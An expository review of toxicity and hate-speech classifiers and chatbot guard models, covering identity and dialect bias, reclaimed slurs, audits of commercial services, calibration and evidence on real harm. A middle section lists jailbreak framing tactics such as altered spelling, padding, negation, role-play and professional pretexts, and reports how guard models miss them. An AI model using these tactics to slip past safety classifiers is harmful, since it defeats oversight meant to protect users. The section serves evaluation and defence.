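Classifiers can also treat ordinary words as offensive. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw published a test built from thousands of simple sentences with interchangeable identity words. An early toxicity model scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Jigsaw later ran a public competition to reduce this bias.

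The cause is how often such words appear in abuse. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that in HateXplain, a widely used dataset, annotators labelled 85% of the sentences containing neutral words for marginalised groups as hate speech. A model that learned only this would score all such sentences at 0.85. On a forum for gay readers, where "gay" appears constantly and few posts are hateful, that score would be wrong for almost every post.

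Dialect causes a similar problem. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers trained on popular Twitter datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the bias came from the annotators, who were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its likely dialect.

*Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) compared Perspective's toxicity scores for tweets by drag performers and other public accounts. Some performers had higher average scores than white nationalists. The paper draws on linguistic research into "mock impoliteness", the banter in the table above, in which LGBTQ people trade insults to cope with hostility. The comparison also reflects the opposite error, since a white nationalist who writes politely will get low scores for hateful posts.

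These three studies describe classifiers that are now at least five years old, but language models had the same problem by 2024. USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) reports that Dorn and Kezar found these models routinely mislabel queer people's reclaimed slurs as harmful.

Wang and Song's results suggest that identity words alone now matter less. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, partly because HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups. These slurs accounted for 8 of the model's 13 errors. On sentences that were identical apart from the group, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points.

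### An audit of commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues audited five of the services that many platforms buy, sending them about five million queries in total between March and August 2024. Two of the audit's four datasets clearly show the effect of vocabulary. HateXplain consists of short posts with many explicit insults and slurs, while ToxiGen consists mostly of machine-written statements, both hateful and harmless, that don't use such words.

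| Service | False positives, HateXplain | Missed hate, HateXplain | False positives, ToxiGen | Missed hate, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44% | 20% | 7% | 52% |
| Google | 77% | 4% | 39% | 36% |
| Microsoft | 61% | 10% | 16% | 64% |
| OpenAI | 41% | 9% | 6% | about 54% |
| Perspective | 42% | 21% | 1% | 75% |

(The audit prints 33% for OpenAI's missed hate on ToxiGen, but the accuracy and false-positive rate beside it imply about 54%.)

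Every service flagged many more harmless posts on HateXplain than on ToxiGen, and missed much more hate on ToxiGen. Perspective, for example, flagged 42% of the harmless posts on HateXplain and missed three-quarters of the hateful statements on ToxiGen. An operator who raised the threshold to avoid flagging people who swear would miss even more politely worded hate.

The researchers isolated the effect of identity words by swapping a word for a marginalised group with one for a dominant group and leaving the rest of the sentence alone. "Gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average. Words for women and Black people had a small effect, and words for Latino people often lowered the score slightly. OpenAI's service was the least affected overall.

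The researchers also read a sample of 928 false positives. Counterspeech made up 6% to 9% of each service's false positives. Neutral sentences flagged merely for naming a group made up 27% of Microsoft's errors but 6% of Perspective's. They judged that 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives were hateful, so the service had been right to flag them.

OpenAI released a new moderation model in September 2024, just after the audit ended, and Perspective closes this month. The audit's exact rates now matter less than its method, which a buyer can repeat on any service.

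### When members of the group are the judges

HateCheck contains only texts whose labels nearly everyone accepts. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 texts, 100 each with the n-word, a homophobic slur and "bitch". About half are tweets, and the rest come from existing datasets of hateful or toxic text. The 21 annotators, who belonged to groups that have reclaimed the slurs, said whether they would want each post reported if the writer belonged to the group, and then if the writer did not.

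For the n-word and the homophobic slur, annotators were generally more tolerant when the writer belonged to the targeted group. Perspective has no information about who wrote a post, and its scores for the n-word were much closer to the annotators' judgements when the writer was assumed to be an outsider. The average gap between its score and the share of annotators who wanted a post reported was 0.14 under that assumption and 0.42 when the writer was assumed to be Black. Perspective even gave a high score to a British post about smoking twenty cigarettes, because the slang word for cigarettes is also a slur.

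The annotators often disagreed about whether a slur was reclaimed at all. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21 for "bitch", 0.10 for the homophobic slur and −0.03 for the n-word, where agreement was no better than chance.

This makes a later audit of the same posts hard to interpret. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compared eight systems and Perspective with the annotators' majority vote. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for "bitch" and mostly below zero for the n-word. Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language reclaimed within Black communities. That may be true, but the systems also agreed most with the annotators where the annotators agreed most with each other. If a majority vote is close to random, even a system that read every post correctly would have a kappa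 near zero.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two, regardless of how accurate the labels were. It performs well elsewhere, but its developers built it to screen chatbot conversations, which makes it a poor choice for social-media posts containing slurs.

Chance and Chang also tried explaining reclaimed language in the prompt. This helped some models, ShieldGemma most of all, but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. Adding a sentence that said reclaimed language is allowed lowered ShieldGemma's average score by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, which made derogatory posts easier to miss. An operator who adds such a sentence should check how much real abuse then falls below the threshold.

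### Should a classifier know who is speaking?

In their paper on Perspective's closure, Hartmann and colleagues argue that any successor to Perspective should use information about who is speaking, who is being targeted and what came before. They argue that this context can help distinguish counterspeech and reclaimed language from the attacks they resemble, and that a tool should flag when the context is missing.

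They also acknowledge that a platform would have to hold more personal data about the people most at risk if it leaks. A classifier that takes sexual orientation into account needs either a record of it or a guess. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a system that estimates from a tweet and the user's biography whether the writer is LGBTQ+, and uses the estimate to detect reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish. Its results were statistically comparable to those of a strong BERT classifier without that step, so the estimate brought no demonstrated benefit.

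Identity is also easy to fake. If a rainbow flag in a biography lowers the score, people who want to post slurs will add one. A gay user who hides their sexuality for safety is scored more strictly, and has to come out to the platform to speak as freely as others do. Even knowing the writer's identity for certain wouldn't settle every case, since annotators who were told to treat it as known still disagreed about what to report.

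The case for conversational context is stronger. A platform already has the thread, which is often enough to identify a quotation or a reply to abuse. The thread can also help with banter, for example if the target answers in kind or reports the comment. A group for gay users could set one rule on reclaimed slurs for everyone who posts there, without recording anyone's sexuality. Outsiders could exploit that rule, so the group would still need members to report abuse and moderators who know its habits.

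## Text framed to mislead a classifier, including jailbreak prompts

Adversarial framing means choosing wording or other signals so that a classifier will misjudge a text, such as adding a rainbow flag to a biography so that a slur will score lower. Framing is adversarial only if the writer intends to mislead. A teenager who spells an insult the way their friends do, or a novelist who asks a chatbot to play a murderer, may produce text that is just as hard to classify without that intent. A jailbreak prompt is adversarial framing used to get a chatbot to give an answer it would normally refuse.

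The common types are easy to describe in general terms:

- Altered spelling changes the letters of an offensive word but leaves it readable.
- Harmless padding surrounds hostile text with friendly or irrelevant words.
- Negation adds a word such as "not", which changes what a phrase means but leaves its vocabulary intact.
- Fiction and role-play put a request into a story or address it to a character.
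- A claimed professional purpose presents a request as research, journalism or other work.

All five also have innocent uses. People make typing errors, novelists write about crime, and nurses need to know about overdoses. A classifier has no access to the writer's purpose, so it can only detect whether a text looks adversarial.

Negation can cause false alarms. In *Not-in-Perspective*, Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026) inserted "not" before the offensive words in about 800 toxic comments and treated the results as harmless. Perspective scored only 0.3% of them below 0.5. They then added a rule that finds a negated phrase, subtracts its score from 1 and averages the result with the score for the rest of the comment. This lowered the score for "not an idiot" from 0.93 to 0.07, and the best versions of the rule passed 82% to 87% of the comments.

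They had used Perspective's own scores to choose which words to negate, which may exaggerate its failure. They also didn't test the rule on hostile comments that contain "not", such as "I'm not saying you're an idiot, but everyone else is." The rule might let many of those through as well, and this would count as success in a test made up only of supposedly harmless comments.

### Harm and frame

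Whether a request is harmful and whether it looks adversarial are separate questions, which gives four combinations:

| | Plain | Adversarial-looking frame |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A request for help finding an ex-partner's secret address | The same request, addressed to a detective in a story |
| Harmless | A question about renewing a passport | A request for a scene in which a detective interviews a witness |

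A test can't show whether a classifier detects harm or only the framing unless it includes harmless role-play and fiction. Suppose a guard model flags anything that contains dangerous vocabulary or role-play. If the test mixes plain and framed harmful requests with ordinary questions about passports and recipes, this model could have a recall of 100% and no false positives, the same result as a model that recognised harm. On harmless role-play and fiction, the first model would flag every prompt and the second would flag none.

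### Tests for the four combinations

Vidgen and colleagues built DynaHate in 2021 by having trained annotators try to write texts, hateful or harmless, that a hate-speech classifier would get wrong. The annotators saw the classifier's label for each text. The researchers then retrained the classifier on the new texts and repeated the process, for four rounds in all. From the second round, annotators also wrote minimal contrasts like those in HateCheck. The dataset has about 40,000 texts, 54% of them hateful. Because the annotators were trying to cause errors, a classifier's error rate on DynaHate will usually be much higher than on ordinary posts.

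In 2024, Han and colleagues, who developed WildGuard, published a test of chatbot prompts called WildGuardTest. They applied tactics from real users' jailbreak attempts to both harmful and harmless requests. The test has 341 harmful and 455 harmless adversarial prompts, along with 413 harmful and 490 harmless plain ones.

XSTest and OR-Bench test for a different kind of false alarm. XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, has 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words or mention sensitive topics, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench by having language models rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that still sound suspicious, then having other models screen the results. Its 80,000 prompts therefore depend on models' judgements of what is harmless. Both tests mainly cover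 alarming words and topics, so a guard model could do well on them and still flag most harmless role-play.

### Results for guard models

The clearest results for all four combinations come from Lin, You and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect-Guard*. They retrained Llama Guard 3 on 1,000 prompts in two ways. One version learned only to give the correct verdict. The other, Reflect-Guard, learned to write a short analysis of the prompt's intent before its verdict. Their precision and recall figures, combined with the number of prompts in each group, give these rates on WildGuardTest:

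| Version of Llama Guard 3 | Recall, plain | Recall, adversarial | False positives, plain | False positives, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 51% | 2% | 7% |
| Trained on verdicts | 86% | 84% | 4% | 17% |
| Trained to write an analysis first | 82% | 92% | 3% | 28% |

The original model misses almost half of the harmful adversarial prompts. Training on verdicts makes it flag more adversarial prompts, both harmful and harmless. It also makes the model better at separating the two, as the gap between recall and the false positive rate widens from 44 percentage points to 68.

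Writing an analysis before the verdict did not widen the gap further. Reflect-Guard caught 26 more harmful adversarial prompts than the version trained on verdicts, but wrongly flagged 51 more harmless ones, including a prompt that asked an "editor" to review a controversial academic article. Lin and colleagues argue that the extra recall justifies the extra false positives because a false positive only causes an unnecessary refusal. But if 20 of every 1,000 adversarial-looking prompts were harmful, Reflect-Guard would catch about 18 of them and refuse about 276 harmless requests, while the version trained on verdicts would catch 17 and refuse 166. All of these results come from a single training run, so small differences between the two versions may be due to chance.

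Lin and colleagues also used 282 jailbreak prompts from JailbreakBench, another public test. Reflect-Guard caught 98.2% of them, and the version trained on verdicts caught all 282. The prompts were all harmful, so these figures don't count the false alarms on harmless role-play.

Other recent studies give recall and false-positive rates on different mixtures of prompts:

| Guard model | Recall | False positives | Harmless prompts in the test |
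|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 82.0% | 8.8% | Nearly all plain |
| WildGuard | 78.0% | 8.2% | Nearly all plain |
| HaloGuard 1.0 (0.8 billion parameters) | 90.5% | 4.3% | Mixed, over seven benchmarks |
| LR-Guard | 96.7% | about 9% | All adversarial-looking |

The Qwen3Guard and WildGuard figures come from *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), which tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Most of the harmful prompts were jailbreaks, but nearly all the harmless ones were everyday questions and conversations. The low false-positive rates are therefore weak evidence of how often the models wrongly flag harmless prompts that look adversarial.

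Young also wrote 145 new prompts, of which 135 were harmful. Qwen3Guard's accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. Judging from the counts, its recall fell from about 90% to about a third, so the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts doesn't explain the drop. Young suspects that the public prompts had been in the models' training data. But the new prompts relied heavily on professional pretexts and may have been harder.

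LR-Guard's figures come from *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), which tested it on WildJailbreak. The standard evaluation set has 2,000 harmful adversarial prompts and 210 harmless ones. If LR-Guard was tested on that set, its F1 of 97.85% implies that it wrongly flagged about 19 of the 210 harmless prompts. Flagging every prompt in the set would score 95%, so the F1 is less impressive than it sounds.

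Some new models seem to raise fewer false alarms on XSTest. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard, Arbiter, wrongly flagged 12 of the 250 harmless prompts (4.8%). *SelfGuard* (2026) found that four jailbreak detectors that read images as well as text had false-positive rates of 6.9% to 34.0% on harmless role-play.

Some apparent classifier errors are mistakes in the labels. *GLiGuard* (2026) found that one benchmark labelled a prompt about wiping out the competition as harmful, although it was ordinary business language. The GLiGuard classifier also made real mistakes, and several of the harmful prompts it missed used elaborate fiction or role-play.

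### How training creates shortcuts

A guard model can learn from its training data to flag requests because of their wording, even when they are harmless. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that guard models flag the same harmful request less often when its wording is less explicit. When Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on indirectly worded harmful requests, the model caught far more of them but also flagged 16% of indirectly worded harmless requests. Adding harmless examples in the same style to the training data cut that figure to 1%, and the model still caught 89% of the difficult harmful requests kept back for testing.

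Harmless training examples can also create the opposite shortcut, where a classifier learns to treat a style of wording as a sign of safety. Karne added OR-Bench prompts, labelled safe, to a training set that had no indirectly worded harmful requests. Recall on adversarial prompts from outside benchmarks fell from 57% to 27%, probably because OR-Bench's harmless prompts are phrased much like disguised harmful ones, and the training set had only safe examples in that style.

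*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid both shortcuts by pairing each type of harmful request with a harmless counterpart that keeps the topic and vocabulary but changes the intent or framing. The model's low average false-positive rate is consistent with this approach working. However, two of its seven benchmarks, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain no harmless prompts in their usual versions, and the average doesn't show how the model handles harmless role-play.

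### Accurate verdicts with untrustworthy scores

A guard model can give the right verdict on most jailbreak prompts while its scores remain poor guides to how likely it is to be right. Liu and colleagues tested this on prompts and answers from HarmBench, a set that includes several types of automated jailbreak. Six of their nine models judge both prompts and answers, and the other three judge only answers. The table gives expected calibration error in per cent, with averages for the ordinary benchmarks:

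| Guard model | Prompts, ordinary | Prompts, jailbreak | Answers, ordinary | Answers, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 69.3 | 22.7 | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 59.6 | 23.2 | 24.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 46.2 | 24.0 | 20.8 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 22.7 | 40.4 | 26.1 | 21.5 |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 22.0 | 54.4 | 19.4 | 12.1 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 34.9 | 18.8 | 13.1 |
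| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | 28.0 | 27.1 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | 17.8 | 19.8 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 11.4 | 12.9 |

WildGuard's F1 on the jailbreak prompts was 92.8%, despite its calibration error of 34.9%. To see how both can be true, suppose a hypothetical model scores 87 of 100 harmful prompts at 0.52 and the other 13 at 0.48. At a threshold of 0.5, it catches 87% of them, for an F1 of 93%. But its confidence in every classification is only 52%, while 87% of its classifications are correct, so its calibration error is 35 percentage points. Raising the threshold to 0.55 would make it miss all 100 prompts.

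WildGuard's real scores were surely more varied, but the published figures suggest a similar problem. An F1 of 92.8% limits the share of wrong verdicts, $E$, to

$$E\le\frac{2(1-F_1)}{2-F_1}=13.4\%$$

Overconfidence can't add more to the calibration error than the share of verdicts that are wrong, so at least 21.5 of the 34.9 points must come from verdicts whose confidence was too low. But Liu and colleagues also tried a correction that appears to have pulled WildGuard's scores towards 0.5. This should have made underconfidence worse, yet the error fell slightly, to 34.3%. It is therefore uncertain whether WildGuard is mainly overconfident or underconfident on these prompts.

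That correction was temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant chosen on separate labelled data. It changes the confidence of each verdict but not the verdict itself at a threshold of 0.5. Contextual calibration gives the model a blank input and corrects for any bias towards one label. WildGuard, for instance, gave a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe. Contextual calibration reduced the error on jailbreak prompts for five of the six models, and lowered WildGuard's to 26.2%, but it raised WildGuard's average error on ordinary prompts from 14.4% to 24.1%. Batch calibration, which corrects for the average prediction over a batch of unlabelled texts, increased the error on jailbreak prompts for five of the six models.

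### Judging answers instead of prompts

A prompt's framing should matter less if the classifier checks the chatbot's answer. If a fictional detective's reply contains working instructions for finding someone's address, the reply is harmful whatever story surrounds it. If the chatbot refuses or writes a harmless scene, there is nothing to block. However, the operator has to generate an answer before checking it, and either delay showing it or risk showing part of a harmful one.

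The calibration results partly support checking answers. In the jailbreak test, all six models that judge both prompts and answers were better calibrated on answers, but on the ordinary benchmarks four of the six were worse calibrated on answers. Calibration also varied with the chatbot that wrote the answers. WildGuard's calibration error was 9.2% on answers from Qwen and 37.3% on answers from Koala, an older chatbot, but there were only about 60 answers from each, so chance could account for some of the difference.

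Guard models don't always assess an answer separately from its prompt. Liu and colleagues paired 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts with a blank answer, which can't be harmful, and had three Llama Guard models classify the answer. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank answer an average 63% probability of being safe after a safe prompt, but only 16% after an unsafe one. The other two models showed the same pattern. An unsafe prompt can therefore make a guard model rate a harmless answer as unsafe, which reduces the benefit of checking answers.

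More recent results suggest that classifiers still have difficulty judging answers. *RealGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores on WildGuardTest's answers of 66.7% for Llama Guard 4, 75.6% for WildGuard and 79.3% for the strict setting of Qwen3Guard-8B. About 17% of the answers in this test are harmful, compared with about 44% of the prompts, and this by itself lowers F1 on answers. But *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) found that recall was the problem for its own models, which easily flagged WildGuardTest's adversarial prompts but missed many of the harmful answers. An operator that can check both prompts and answers has reason to do so, and to measure the errors of each check separately.

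### Differences between groups, and inside the model

Altered wording may also affect the classification of comments about some groups more than others. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) studied this in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* with two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, each trained on either Jigsaw comments or ToxiGen statements. They used a program to replace words in each text until the classification changed. This worked on 33% to 69% of the texts, depending on the classifier. They then looked for the parts of the classifiers that the altered texts had affected.

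An attention head is a component that combines information from different words in a text, and each of these encoders has 144 of them. The researchers switched off one head at a time and checked whether the classifier then labelled the altered texts correctly. For RoBERTa trained on Jigsaw comments, switching off a single head raised accuracy on these texts from almost zero to about 70%. That head was also the most important for classifying unaltered comments. In the ToxiGen classifiers, switching off the most affected head raised accuracy by only about 24 percentage points, and other heads mattered more for unaltered text.

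The 70% figure is less impressive than it looks, because much of the apparent repair could come from disabling toxicity detection. Only 583 of the 7,400 Jigsaw comments that the researchers tried to alter were toxic, but the attack succeeded on 2,415, so at least 76% of the successfully altered comments were harmless ones that RoBERTa now called toxic. A classifier that called every comment harmless would get all of those right. The researchers' tests suggest that the head detects toxicity, since switching off the two most affected heads lowered accuracy on unaltered comments by under 2 points when 10% of them were toxic, but by 37 points when 90% were.

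Switching off two of BERT's attention heads raised its accuracy on altered Jigsaw comments by 50 percentage points for those mentioning Black people, 58 for white people and 90 for Hindus. In the ToxiGen data, the smallest gain was 10 points, for statements about Chinese people. Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that vulnerability to altered text is unequal across groups, but their figures show how much switching off the heads improved accuracy for each group, not how often altered wording had fooled the classifier. Accuracy could also rise more for groups with more harmless comments in the altered set if switching off the heads simply made BERT label fewer comments as toxic. Some groups, including Hindus, had fewer than 30 examples. Comparing how often the attack succeeded for each group, separately for toxic and harmless comments, would test the conclusion more directly.

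## Whether a high score means real harm

A classifier's error rate shows how often it disagrees with human labels. Operators usually care more about whether anyone gets hurt. To conclude from a high score that a text does serious harm, someone has to accept four premises:

1. Annotators' labels capture harm.
2. The classifier reproduces those labels on the kind of text it is scoring.
3. A higher score means worse harm.
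4. The text alone shows whether it is harmful.

Even a classifier that reproduced its annotators' labels perfectly would mislabel harm if the annotators were wrong or if the harm depended on something they never saw.

### Labels and effects on people

Annotators who apply Jigsaw's definition of toxicity are partly predicting whether a comment would drive people away. Researchers can check that prediction by observing what people do after encountering such comments. The results differ between people who receive abuse and people who only see it directed at others.

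Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023), in *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, studied recipients. They examined 57 million comments on the personal talk pages of 8.5 million editors, in six languages. For each editor who received a toxic comment, they counted the days with at least one edit in the 100 days before and after it. They then compared the change with that of equally active editors who had received a non-toxic comment:

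$$\Delta=(\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{toxic}}-(\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{non-toxic}}$$

Suppose the first group's active days fell from 12 to 9, and the second's from 12 to 10.2. Then $\Delta$ is −3 − (−1.8), or −1.2 days. English Wikipedia's actual figure was also −1.2, and the other five editions ranged from −0.3 to −1.9. Newcomers seemed the most vulnerable. Editors who received a toxic comment after their first or second edit were 1.8 times less likely to continue than those who did not.

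These results are correlational. Smirnov and colleagues acknowledge that a dispute over an article could both provoke an insult and make its target give up editing. Their preprint was titled *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, and the published version replaced "reduce" with "are associated with". Editors' own accounts suggest that abuse causes some departures. In a 2015 survey of 3,845 Wikipedians, 20% of those who had witnessed harassment said they stopped contributing for a while, and 5% said they stopped altogether.

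The best causal evidence concerns onlookers. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. After two weeks of recording, the extension began hiding every post or comment with a Detoxify score above 0.3 from a random half of the participants, without telling them. Over six weeks, it hid about 7% of the content they would otherwise have been shown.

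| Effect of hiding toxic posts | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | −9.2% | No clear change | −6.8% |
| Adverts seen | −27% | −5.7% (borderline) | Not measured |
| Toxicity score of people's own posts | −30% | −25% | No clear change |

People spent less time on Facebook and YouTube when a browser extension hid toxic posts. Jigsaw's definition of a toxic comment as one likely to make people leave a discussion would suggest the opposite. They also spent nearly two more minutes a day on related sites where the extension hid nothing.

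People can keep reading something that upsets them, so time spent is a poor measure of harm. In a separate survey experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. The researchers also asked how much money people would want to read similar posts later. People seemed to want more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, though the evidence was only suggestive. They wanted no more for a profane post, which they found more entertaining than a cleaner version. A toxicity classifier can give high scores to both the hateful and the profane post, although readers appear to experience them quite differently.

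The same team's next experiment measured mental health directly and found, surprisingly, that hiding high-scoring posts made it worse. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid posts with a Perspective score above 0.33 from some of 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit. After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression had risen by 0.15 standard deviations relative to the control group, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms had risen by 12 percentage points. Hiding the same proportion of posts at random had no such effect, so seeing fewer posts doesn't explain the increase.

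Loneliness also rose, by 0.34 standard deviations. The researchers think the filter removed not just hostility but also signs of what friends and political allies were arguing about. The harm to mental health was close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where people follow topics more than friends.

This finding needs replication. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.25 standard deviations. The team's 2025 experiment found no significant effect on wellbeing, although only about half the participants answered its final survey. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) also found no effect on wellbeing among 9,386 people over six months, but that result pools five redesigned feeds, only one of which demoted toxic posts.

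If the mental-health result holds, hiding posts that score above 0.33 is bad for the average person who would otherwise scroll past them. Hiding them could still protect the people they attack, but the experiment was not designed to measure that.

Other experiments changed more than toxicity, which makes them harder to interpret. In an experiment on 8 million users of an Indian video platform, Kalra (2025) replaced the personalised feed with random posts. Exposure to toxic content fell by 27% and use of the platform by 35%, but the random feed also took away the videos people liked. A feed tested at Northwestern University (2026) demoted toxic posts and the most prolific posters, and promoted constructive discussion. It cut exposure to toxic content while preserving people's enjoyment, so reducing toxicity does not necessarily drive users away.

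*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) also provides causal evidence of political effects. In its ten-day experiment, 1,256 people on X saw either more or less content expressing partisan animosity and antidemocratic attitudes. Those who saw less felt warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt colder. But the researchers selected posts for these particular attitudes, and a general toxicity score might not pick out the same ones.

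Stray and colleagues found that a feed that demoted toxic posts slightly reduced hostility between parties. That feed also promoted constructive posts, so demoting toxic ones may not explain the whole reduction. The researchers found no change in support for partisan violence across all five feeds.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite research linking online hate speech to attacks on minorities. They also cite what they consider strong evidence that reducing the supply of hateful content can curb hate crimes. This research supports moderating hate speech in general, but it does not show that any particular comment with a high score makes violence more likely.

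Labels therefore seem to correspond to some harm, especially when abuse is addressed to someone or expresses hatred of a group. There is only weak evidence that swearing harms people who merely see it in a feed.

### Agreement with the labels

Detoxify seems to reproduce its annotators' labels very well on comments from the same source as its training data. In Jigsaw's first competition, which tested it on such comments, its area under the ROC curve was 0.986, close to perfect. That score is a poor guide to its accuracy on sarcastic hate or reclaimed slurs, on which classifiers do much worse.

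According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. It also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, so a threat after that point had no effect on the score.

Close agreement with a benchmark's labels can also be misleading. Many toxicity benchmarks inherited their labels from the annotation scheme behind Perspective's training data. Hartmann and colleagues point out that a high score on such a benchmark shows that the classifier has learned the scheme, not that the scheme is right. If annotators overlooked polite contempt, the benchmark will count a classifier's failure to flag it as correct.

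### Circular evaluation

The problem gets worse with circular evaluation, where developers use the same tool to filter a language model's training data, label further examples and grade the finished model. Harmful text that the tool can't detect passes through the filter, gets labelled harmless and isn't counted in the final test.

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 answers, of which 60 are harmful and rude and 40 are harmful but polite. A classifier that relies on vocabulary flags the 60 rude ones and another 50 harmless answers that contain swearing. The chatbot's developers then retrain it until the classifier flags nothing, so the measured rate of toxicity falls from 11% to zero. If the retraining removes the harm from the rude answers and leaves the polite ones unchanged, the true rate of harm falls only from 10% to 4%, and the chatbot also stops swearing in harmless answers. If it instead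 learns to express the same hostility politely, the true rate stays at 10%. The same classifier can't distinguish these outcomes, because it flags nothing in either.

Hartmann and colleagues report that Google and DeepMind used Perspective to filter training text, and that researchers used its scores as training labels and to evaluate the resulting models. They warn that filtering removes a disproportionate amount of African American English and LGBTQ people's writing, because Perspective flags both too often. Models then learn less about how these groups speak, and a test that uses Perspective can't detect the loss.

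A classifier's standard for toxicity can also change without anyone noticing. RealToxicityPrompts is a widely used set of sentence openings for testing whether a language model continues with toxic text, and its toxicity labels came from Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same prompts with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on a well-known benchmark.

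Using the same classifier to carry out an intervention and to measure its effect is reasonable when the question is whether the intervention worked as intended. The 2025 field experiment used Detoxify to choose which posts to hide, and then to confirm that the average toxicity of people's feeds had fallen by 73%. The scores of people's own posts also fell, but this is harder to interpret. People may have become kinder, or may just have sworn less after seeing less swearing. Human readers who didn't know which group each post came from could distinguish the two. A second classifier might not, especially if it shared training labels with the first, as Detoxify and Perspective partly do.

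### Confidence is not severity

Because a score estimates how often raters object, nothing makes it rise with the damage a text does. Compare a common insult with the threat about a daughter's journey home from school, and suppose that raters object to them at these rates:

| Comment | Share of raters who object | Severity, out of 10 | Share × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're an idiot." | 0.97 | 2 | 1.9 |
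| "I know what time your daughter leaves school. I'd delete that post." | 0.60 | 9 | 5.4 |

A classifier that predicted these shares perfectly would rank the insult above the threat, because nearly everyone recognises the insult, while some raters read the threat as a clumsy warning. Multiplying by severity reverses the order, but the classifier has no severity figures, so they have to come from someone's judgement about consequences.

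Detoxify's real scores can be just as misleading. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report a score of 0.63 for "Women are not as smart as men", which they count as a success because it was above their threshold. The complaint about "this stupid essay" is no more harmful, but it scored 0.997, possibly with a different version of the model.

Annotators on Jigsaw's data could choose "very toxic" as well as "toxic", but the main toxicity score merges the two, as Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues explain, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean severe toxicity. Detoxify has a separate score for severe toxicity, which should be more useful for finding extreme abuse. That score still estimates whether a text belongs to a class, so 0.8 doesn't mean twice as much harm as 0.4.

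The Wikipedia study provides better evidence that a high score means real harm. Smirnov and colleagues found a larger drop in editors' activity when they set a higher score threshold for counting a comment as toxic. They interpret this as an effect of greater severity, but it could also come from fewer false alarms. Suppose every abusive comment reduces its recipient's activity by two active days and harmless comments have no effect. If raising the threshold increases the share of abusive comments among those counted as toxic from 50% to 90%, the average loss rises from 1 active day to 1.8, even though every abusive comment does the same damage.

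Either explanation gives some support to using scores, because among many similar comments, those with higher scores probably do more harm on average. But it is a mistake to apply that average to a single comment or to use scores to compare very different kinds of abuse.

### What the text leaves out

The same words can do different amounts of harm depending on how often they arrive, who sends them and who receives them.

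Repetition is the clearest case. Suppose a stranger sends a woman "Nice coat today" every morning for 30 days, and each message scores 0.02. The average and the maximum are both 0.02. Treating the scores as independent probabilities gives a higher figure for the chance that at least one message is toxic:

$$1-(1-0.02)^{30}\approx 0.45$$

But one compliment on her coat from each of 30 friends would produce the same 0.45. The harm comes from one person's persistence, which can't be detected by combining scores unless the system also records who sent each message.

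The harm a comment does also depends on the speaker's power. "You won't be here next month" may be a joke between colleagues, but from a manager it can be a threat to someone's livelihood. A comment from a celebrity with a million followers can also bring thousands of hostile replies, while the same comment from an unknown account brings none.

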